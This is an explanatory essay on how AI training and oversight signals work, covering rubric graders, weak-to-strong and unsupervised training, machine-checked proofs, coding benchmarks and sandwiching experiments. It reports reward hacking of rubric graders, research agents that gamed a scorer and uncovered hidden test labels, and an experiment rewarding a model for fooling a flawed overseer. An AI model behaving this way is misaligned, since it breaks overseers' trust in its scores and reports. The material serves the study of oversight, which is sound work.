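With a rubric, experts do their work before the model answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench's rubrics, an average of about 19 conversations per physician. An AI grader then checks a model's answer against each criterion, and the physicians don't have to return when a new model comes out.

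Other researchers can also reuse the rubrics that experts write. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and used GPT-4.1 to check 41,180 criteria. At a minute per criterion, physicians would have needed almost 700 hours.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much time it takes to have experts grade every answer instead. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI work with a human version without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour, and the researchers collected nine per task for each model. If graders made each comparison separately, the grading took about 2,000 hours of expert time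 per model.

To save some of that time, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the comparisons as the professionals would. It doesn't use a rubric, but as with graders that do, it matters whether it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. For medical rubrics, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) collects results for HealthBench's original grader and for MedHELM, a set of clinical tasks graded by a jury of models. *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested other graders against HealthBench's physicians.

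| Grader | Measure | With experts | Experts with each other | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | Similar | *EvidenceAgentBench* |
| Gemma-4-31B, HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 | *MeditronFO* |
| Several graders, 52 HealthBench cases | Balanced F1 | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Jury of models, MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 | *EvidenceAgentBench* |
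| Trained grader, GDPval | Share of comparisons | 66% | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues |

Automated graders agree with an expert about as well as a second expert would, sometimes slightly better or worse. That is a modest standard, because experts often disagree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their grader a full substitute for professionals.

The HealthBench figures also come from physicians checking the grader on only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations. In the AI Overviews study, physicians wrote 85% of the criteria for a single conversation each, and those may be easier or harder to grade. Scores depend on the grader too. *MeditronFO* reports that its grader scored one model 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria than OpenAI's grader had. A developer can still compare models scored by the same grader, but should give little weight to the absolute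 scores.

### Models that learn the checklist

A rubric that works well for testing can fail as a training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on medical and science questions, rewarding them for each rubric item that an AI grader marked as met. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the items for which the trained model had newly earned credit.

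The share of new credits in medicine that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini. It stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. About a third of the bad credits went to answers that contained only one of two things an item required. Splitting such items should help. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad scoring principles for health advice with small yes-or-no items, and agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

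A stronger grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the untrained medical model and the one trained with the stronger grader. Judging by the rubric, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by about one point on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

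The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to items that reward an answer for telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy these items by adding the same sentence to every answer.

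The experiment is limited evidence about expert-written rubrics because its training rubrics were machine-made and the judges that preferred the untrained model were AI models, which may rate long answers lower than patients would. But HealthBench's physicians also put 76% of the weight in their rubrics on what an answer should contain. This is understandable, since a doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer about warfarin but not every false or distracting thing a model might add.

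Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. Leaving items out can't add a missing penalty, though, so experts would probably need to read samples of the answers during training and add penalties for whatever has gone wrong. This would use up some of the time that the rubric saved.

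### Fewer labels at a higher price

Experts can also judge more accurately by taking more time. Suppose an AI agent changes a company's software and an engineer has to decide whether the change is safe. In a day, she could read the surrounding code, write tests and look for a hidden vulnerability. She couldn't do all that in five minutes, and the agent may make hundreds of changes a day.

When expert hours are the constraint, as they are here, the limit on oversight is how much the company will spend on each change. An oversight method is then worth having if it gives more accurate labels for the same money, or equally accurate labels for less.

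How carefully to label each example depends on what it takes to produce the rest of the example. In GDPval, for example, two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had a clear winner and experts' errors were independent, each expert would be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. When measuring a win rate near 50%, a label that is right with probability *p* provides about (2*p* − 1)² as much information as a perfect label.

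| | One expert per task | Majority of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is right | 82% | 92% |
| Value, compared with a perfect label | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Value per expert hour, if only grading takes time | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Value per expert hour, if each task also takes seven hours to produce | 0.053 | 0.070 |

If new tasks take no expert time, it's better to grade three times as many tasks once each than to grade each task three times. But GDPval's tasks took professionals an average of seven hours to complete. When those hours are included, getting three opinions per task gives about a third more value per expert hour than getting one.

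A larger model can also make examples expensive, because each attempt at a long task uses a lot of computing power. When each attempt costs more, a careful label is a smaller share of the total cost, so a developer may do better with fewer attempts and better labels. The argument is stronger if larger models learn more from each example.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results support spending money on better verdicts rather than more of them. With the cheap grader, the model's score on HealthBench peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the expensive grader, the score was still rising at the end. More verdicts from the cheap grader would not have helped, because its errors were consistent and the model was learning to exploit them. But the results don't show that quality matters more for larger models. When they repeated the cheap-grader experiment with models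 of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of bad credits rose by about 25 percentage points at every size, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

Other results favour cheap labels. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of about five online workers was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single worker. Complementary labels likewise combine many weak judgments into a precise estimate. In both cases, having many labels makes up for the lower quality of each one because the errors largely cancel out.

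Combining cheap labels with specialist ones is often sensible, because cheap labels are much more useful when the developer knows how often they are wrong. Suppose reviewers agree with a model's yes-or-no answers 86% of the time. The model might be 86% accurate and the reviewers perfect, or the model might be 95% accurate and the reviewers right 90% of the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, a problem that *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes in general form. If specialists carefully settle a sample of the questions and find that the reviewers are right 90% of the time, the developer can correct the estimate: (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.95. The correction fails if the reviewers and the model tend to make the same mistakes, so the specialists' sample has to be large enough to reveal that too.

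## Which training signals need no expert labels?

Even well-chosen expert labels cost money, and on some questions no expert can supply them. Developers can instead train a model on labels from a less capable supervisor, on labels for easier questions, or on its own answers, selected for how well they fit together. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

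Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it becomes more accurate than the supervisor. In most experiments the supervisor is a small AI model, which stands in for a person overseeing a more capable system.

A strong model may outperform the supervisor whose labels it is trained on, even though training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. A model that has read a vast amount of medical text may already separate safe advice from unsafe advice, and need the labels only to learn which distinction the developer wants. Suppose a trainee nurse labels 1,000 of the health model's answers as safe or unsafe and gets 200 wrong. If her mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, and actual safety is the pattern that best fits her labels. But if most of them come from a belief that painkillers sold without a prescription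 are always harmless, the model can learn that belief as easily as it can learn which answers are actually safe.

Researchers report the performance gap recovered, with the weak supervisor's accuracy as the baseline:

(student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (student trained on ground truth − weak supervisor)

The nurse's labels are 80% accurate. If a model trained on them scores 89%, and a copy trained on correct labels scores 95%, the first model has recovered (89 − 80) ÷ (95 − 80), or 60%, of the gap between the nurse and the copy. This calculation requires correct labels, so experiments on the method still use them even though the method doesn't.

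In December 2023, OpenAI introduced the idea of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, but this required an extra training term that encouraged it to be confident in its own answers, even where the weak labels disagreed. Training on the labels alone left it far from its full ability. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* adds that such techniques often gave no useful signal for reward models, which predict the answers people prefer.

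In April 2026 Anthropic reported much better results when AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one in predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

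Many of the agents' ideas relied on comparing the weak labels with signals from the strong model. One such idea kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model internally grouped similar examples, and recovered 75% of the gap.

The 97% figure is probably too optimistic. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Agents also discovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't expected any of this. When they tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the model's preferences well enough, and that the idea may still be sound. Even so, the agents found these label-free methods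 by checking their attempts against correct labels, which doctors would have had to write for a medical task.

More labels from the nurse wouldn't remove the remaining errors. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues analysed a mathematical model in which the student improves at first, then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias. More labels can even do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of labelled examples grew. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels.

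Developers can also try to discard the wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to learn which weak labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects among imperfect labels for biological reasoning. But if the strong model makes the same mistake about painkillers as the nurse, its internal activity may not reveal that her labels are wrong. A doctor who checked a few dozen of her labels on each subject would have a better chance of noticing the mistake.

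### Easy labels for hard questions

The nurse's labels would be more accurate if she labelled only the questions she could answer. Easy-to-hard generalization relies on this. Ordinary annotators might label advice about drinking water during a fever, and the developer would hope the model applied the same standard of correctness to drug interactions.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college level. Easy data could even be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more errors.

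Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion after measuring difficulty differently. They took the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions and estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, as designers of school tests do for pupils:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

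A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others.

Training helped mostly on questions about as hard as the ones used in training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next few difficulty levels but much worse on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate. Training on only the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

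The two studies disagree partly because different questions are hard for people and for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and question length, mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. A college question may therefore be no harder for a model than a third-grade one. If so, Hase and colleagues' models may already have been able to answer both, and may have needed the easy labels only to learn what the task was.

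That would still be useful for oversight, because annotators' abilities determine which labels a developer can get, and so human difficulty is the right measure for deciding whom to hire. But easy labels would then save expert time only on questions within the model's existing abilities. Kordi's results suggest that easy labels help much less with questions that are also hard for the model, which may include many that no doctor can answer. The models in that experiment had at most 14 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions, so further training may have had little to add.

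Judging may carry over to harder questions better than answering does. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues found that models trained to write solutions to easy maths problems struggled with harder ones. According to Kordi and colleagues, the same work found that reward models trained on easy problems could judge solutions to harder ones. A developer might therefore train an AI judge using labels for easy problems, and let the model that answers the questions find its own way to solve the hard ones.

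### Answers that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels at all. It tries to draw out what a pretrained model has learned by looking for answers that are consistent with each other. Training a model on such answers is also called consistency training.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed the best-known version, Internal Coherence Maximization. It labels a set of claims as true or false like this:

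1. Give a few claims, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim and ask the pretrained model which label is more likely, given all the labels so far.
3. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best one.
4. Keep the change if it improves the score of the whole set. Otherwise keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to earlier claims, and then train the model on the finished labels.

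The score is α × *P* − *I*, where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. Without *I*, the search could get a high score by labeling everything true, since every label would then be easy to predict.

The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on labels from an outside source.

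| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school maths solutions | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One human label each | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

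Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment after removing the correct labels from the files, and one of the researchers reproduced the findings with separate code. The blog task is the most relevant to oversight because people were only about 60% accurate at it, so training on their labels would have held the model back.

They also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from Anthropic's production reward model, so they measure how well the assistants met the company's existing standards.

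The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who preferred any poem that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference, so its labels were no better than guesses. A hospital's unusual prescribing rules would raise the same problem. Wen and colleagues expect that people will still write the principles a model should follow and check that it has interpreted them correctly.

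### Why consistent answers can be false

An example from Wen and colleagues' paper shows how little logic can settle. A model has to label four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The four claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, and requiring exactly one true claim in each pair leaves four. One of these labellings favours honesty and correct code, and another favours lying and cheating. Both are consistent, and each follows a single idea. The method selects the honest one only because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability.

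*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this choice mathematically. Maximizing coherence amounts to preferring the labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This preference is sensible when labels are scarce, because a pretrained model summarizes a huge amount of text well. But if most of that text describes over-the-counter painkillers as harmless, labels that repeat this claim for a hundred different drugs will be consistent, easy to predict and sometimes dangerously wrong.

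*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a feature other than truth stands out. Llama models were given pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, along with a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, probably because it stood out less to the model. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, the labels from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

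Unbalanced training data also caused problems. Most of the computer commands an AI agent runs are safe, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. They then measured how often each method scored a safe sequence better than a malicious one, which random guessing would do half the time. No unsupervised method exceeded 75%. An easy-to-hard method reached 87% with the larger Llama model, even though its only labels were for simple comparisons of numbers, but only 67% with the smaller model.

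The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. Combining several methods helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably.

These experiments used 2024 models that answered without reasoning first, and did not include the kind of fine-tuning Wen and colleagues used. Newer models might do better. The more lasting problem is that a developer without correct answers may never notice a failure. In the political test, the labels would have looked orderly even though they tracked the wrong thing, and only someone who checked the facts would have noticed.

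Consistency is harder even to define for long tasks. A claim about arithmetic has an obvious opposite to compare it with, but a plan for an experiment could conflict with thousands of facts that nobody has thought to list. According to AISI, nobody knows whether making a model consistent on any fixed number of questions would make it consistent overall.

### Proofs a computer can check

A formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee than consistency does. Mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A model can attempt a theorem a million times, and developers can reward only the attempts that the kernel accepts. No person has to label or judge the attempts, so mathematics doesn't always need a method like debate training.

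The largest demonstration so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read the code, or more than 23 years of full-time work.

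The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what its members had confirmed:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked that the formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had found that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
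- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Computers did everything on this list except compare the theorem statement with its intended meaning. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The theorem statements were identical in both versions, so people had nothing new to check.

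Those statements take up only about twenty lines, but a small mistake in them could matter a great deal. If one said that every zero with a real part greater than 1 lies on the line, it would be trivially true, because the zeta function has no such zeros, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem false would be less dangerous, because nobody could prove it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* looks at statements in the release about Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function. In two of them, changing "greater than" to "at least" would make the theorem false by admitting zeros that lie off the line.

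The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe because nobody could have adjusted it to suit a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before anyone had a proof. But a developer who trains a model on 100,000 formal statements can't have number theorists check each one. If some are accidentally too weak, the model will be rewarded for proving something easier than intended.

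Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, but it still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could be sure of the result long before they understood it. This is valuable for oversight because people can rely on an answer they can't understand, as long as they understand the question.

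Few questions outside mathematics can be stated precisely enough for a proof checker like Lean. To prove that ibuprofen is safe for a patient, somebody would have to define "safe" and write down how the drug acts in the body. Lean could then check that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

Most software has no formal specification, so programmers rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unlike a proof, which can cover every input, tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include. Even a program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion.

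SWE-bench Verified shows how tests can go wrong. It gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and uses tests to check whether the model has fixed them. OpenAI published it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that others stop too.

One reason was that some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole set. If no correct solution could pass those tests, an honest model could score at most about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. The other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. A model that remembers the original fix might pass even a flawed test, so a higher score could reflect memory as much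 as skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In *Separating signal from noise*, it later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well.

Tests also accept work that an expert would reject. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, about AI solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would have. But a developer using those tests to train a model would have rewarded all of these solutions equally.

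The coding company Cognition tries to grade by the maintainer's standard instead. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers helped build the tasks for the first version, at over 40 hours per task. At Mercor's average rate of $110 an hour, each task would cost at least $4,400. The grading combines tests with expert-written rubrics and covers correctness, style and whether a change stays within its scope.

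Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. Six models that had scored 47.0–54.6% on the previous version scored 23.9–45.5% on this one. The new tasks were also larger, so stricter grading explains only part of the drop. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, kept their ranking, but the gap between the leaders and the rest grew considerably.

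FrontierCode is a benchmark, but if a developer used its criteria as a reward, a model might learn to meet them without writing better code. Models trained on medical rubrics similarly learned to meet the rubrics without giving better answers.

### What experts still have to check

The table compares these signals by what they save and what they leave for experts to do.

| Signal | What it removes | Where it fits | Expert work that remains |
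|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Expert labels, though a weaker supervisor still labels | Subjects the strong model already understands and the supervisor gets mostly right | Finding the supervisor's systematic errors |
| Easy-to-hard | Labels on hard questions | Hard questions that resemble the easy ones | Testing a sample of hard answers |
| Unsupervised elicitation | All training labels | Concepts that are prominent in the pretrained model | Checking that the labels track the truth and not something else |
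| Machine-checked proof | Labels and judging | Mathematics and formally specified software | Confirming that the statement says what people meant |
| Software tests | Labels and judging of each solution | Programs with predictable results | Writing good tests and reviewing code that passes |

Experts need to approve a formal statement only once, no matter how long its proof is or how many attempts the proof takes. Good software tests are also reusable, but each new project needs its own, and people have to keep looking for what the tests miss.

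The three methods that rely on a model's existing knowledge suit a much wider range of subjects, including most of medicine, but their failures are the hardest to detect. If a developer trained three copies of the health model, one with each method, and the copies disagreed about a drug, the developer couldn't tell from the training which was right. Doctors would have to compare the copies on difficult questions, which they could do only where they knew the answers.

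## How can oversight be tested once models outperform the experts?

Sandwiching also works only where experts know the answers. Once the model outperforms them, there is nobody more capable than the model to score the result.

A sandwiching experiment would still produce a score once the model outperformed the experts, but the score would no longer be a reliable measure of oversight. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* measures the gap between non-expert and expert supervision. A gap of zero shows that the non-experts did well only if the experts know more than the model. Once the model knows more, it may only show that both groups missed the same mistakes. Experts would also penalize the model for correct answers that they mistakenly believed were wrong.

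*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem, in which evaluators can certify only the distinctions they can make themselves. A radiologist who can't tell two kinds of shadow apart, for example, can't test whether a model can. By asking enough questions, an evaluator can always detect a model that makes fewer distinctions than they do, but one that makes more can appear to be their equal.

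### Where experts have lost their lead

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts at checking long solutions to hard problems. The checkers had to decide whether a solution, or each sentence of it, was sound, and say what was wrong with the flawed ones. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a checker rejects sound work or accepts flawed work.

| Material | Experts | F1, best model and experts | Flaws correctly explained, best model and experts |
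|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical exam questions | One clinician | 0.94, 0.55 | 80%, 34% |
| Surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 0.94, 0.94 | 82%, 85% |
| Arguments about Python programs | Programmers | 0.97, 0.89 | 77%, 60% |
| Lojban, an invented language | One expert | 0.90, 0.92 | 87%, 87% |

On the exam questions, the clinician scored only slightly above the F1 of 0.44 that accepting every solution would have earned. These solutions were unusually misleading because the researchers had mostly picked questions that a version of GPT-4 got wrong. They also note that several clinicians together might have scored higher. In surgery, three clinicians voting together matched the best model. Replacing a single expert with a panel of three may therefore temporarily restore the expert advantage that sandwiching relies on, but it would cost three times as much.

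Lojban was the experts' strongest subject, and only OpenAI's o3 matched them there. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well outperform the experts.

Experts still outperform models at some tasks, such as writing code that software maintainers would accept, where the best of six models scored under 50% on FrontierCode 2.0. In mathematics, however, proof checkers were needed to confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Whether experts can still serve as the upper layer in sandwiching depends on the task, and researchers have to check again with each new model.

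### Moving the whole sandwich down

When researchers can't find an expert who outperforms the model, they can weaken the overseer instead. A doctor with five minutes and no patient chart can judge a debate, and the same doctor with the chart and an afternoon can supply the ground truth. The experiments that hid stories from the judge worked this way. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave some debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have.

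Models can also fill all the roles. Recchia and colleagues found several tasks on which one model did clearly worse than a second, which did worse than the experts or the best model. The first model can act as the judge and the second as the system it oversees. This experiment is cheap to repeat and still works after a developer releases a stronger model.

Both approaches test whether an oversight method makes up for whatever the researchers took away. A doctor given five minutes still has her medical training, so her success would be weak evidence that the method works for a judge who lacks a concept the argument depends on. A weak model may also fail in different ways from a tired or outmatched person.

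### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

A single successful sandwiching experiment may owe its success to a model that never looked for the overseer's weaknesses. One group of researchers dealt with this by pairing a flawed overseer with a better reference overseer, and paying the model extra for any difference between their scores:

reward = flawed overseer's score + α × (flawed overseer's score − reference score)

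Suppose both overseers give an honest answer 3 points, while a misleading answer gets 3 from the flawed overseer and 1 from the reference. If α is 0.5, the honest answer earns 3 and the misleading one earns 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 1), or 4. A larger α rewards the model more for finding mistakes that only the flawed overseer makes.

The researchers used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A small Llama model gave a clue meant to lead a partner to as many of six good words as possible and to none of four bad ones. The partner was a program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it guessed a bad one. The overseers were also programs, so the researchers could choose their flaws exactly. A negligent overseer, for example, did not check some of the bad words.

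When the overseer ignored one bad word and α was 0.375, the partner found about 0.65 fewer good words per game, but the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05, which an overseer watching its own scores would hardly have noticed. The researchers then made the model list the words it was aiming for, so that the overseer only had to check those against the bad words. After that change, a loss of about 0.3 words required a more negligent overseer and an α of 0.75.

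In a third version, a critic named bad words that the partner might guess, and the overseer only had to check the critic's claims. The researchers designed this to make up for negligence, and it did so fully. Neither method helped with an overseer who consistently misjudged how similar two words were, which matches the earlier evidence on shared errors. A judge still has to assess whatever an assistant finds.

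The test shows how hard a model has to be pushed before an oversight method fails, which is more informative than a single success. But it needs a reference overseer who is better than the flawed one, and none exists once models outperform the experts.

### Planting the mistakes

A researcher who puts a mistake into a solution knows where it is, even if no reviewer can find it. The longer version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes five sets of sound and flawed solutions. Some of the flaws were a model's own errors. For others, a model introduced a mistake and people checked or rewrote it.

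For the medical set, two clinicians reviewed each of 319 questions and reported a median of 29 minutes per question. If that was also the average, the reviews took about 308 hours, which would cost around $34,000 at Mercor's average rate. In 97 cases neither clinician chose the answer in the exam's key, so the researchers set those questions aside. That left 222 questions, at an estimated cost of about $150 each.

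Twenty specialists, most of them with PhDs, reviewed flawed solutions that GPT-4 had drafted for a set of graduate-level science questions. The solutions were meant to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the rest. Sometimes they also had to change the answer options, because they couldn't make a convincing case for any of the wrong ones.

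Knowing the exact mistake lets researchers check whether a judge rejected an answer for the right reason. If the judge in a debate about a contract rejects it because of a harmless comma when the real fault is a missing clause, an ordinary accuracy score would count this as a success. Recchia and colleagues also point out that accuracy could fall on harder questions either because judges make more random errors or because honest arguments lose their advantage. The second is much worse for training, and researchers can detect it by checking whether debaters still point to the real flaws.

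Planted mistakes could also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted mistakes and 40 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, reviewers have also caught 80% of the real mistakes, and about ten remain. If they have caught only 20% of the real ones, 160 remain. Researchers can't tell from these counts which case is true, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they used may differ from those of a deceptive model or one trained in debate.

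*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes a more adversarial version. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to catch them with AI help. In principle, this could work above expert level. For example, a model could break one step of a machine-checked proof that nobody fully understands, and the proof checker would confirm that the proof no longer holds. Outside mathematics, somebody still has to establish that the solution was sound before the change.

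### Answers that arrive later

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests testing oversight with research completed after a model's training data ends, which avoids waiting for new results. For example, doctors who haven't seen the results of a recently finished trial could judge a debate between two models, also trained without those results, about whether a new drug will reduce strokes. The trial provides the ground truth, so the test doesn't require any doctor to be able to predict the result.

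Research completed after a model's training data ends is the best substitute for the missing experts, because its results can answer questions that no expert can. The newest models have the most recent training data, which leaves the least research to test them on, while older models leave more but are less capable. If judges are right about 80% of the time, 100 completed trials would measure their accuracy only to within about eight percentage points. A debater with internet access could also look up the results.

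Trial results cover only questions that somebody found a way to settle. They would be of little use for judging whether a treatment plan was the best one available, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under a different plan.

### Does honesty earn more than lying?

Judges' accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight even when the answers are known. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. On school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score over 90%, even though it would believe a dishonest model just as readily.

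Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an agent earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

agent score difference = log(*p*true) − log(*p*false)

Here *p*true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and *p*false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the agent has argued for that one. The logarithm is natural. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1.

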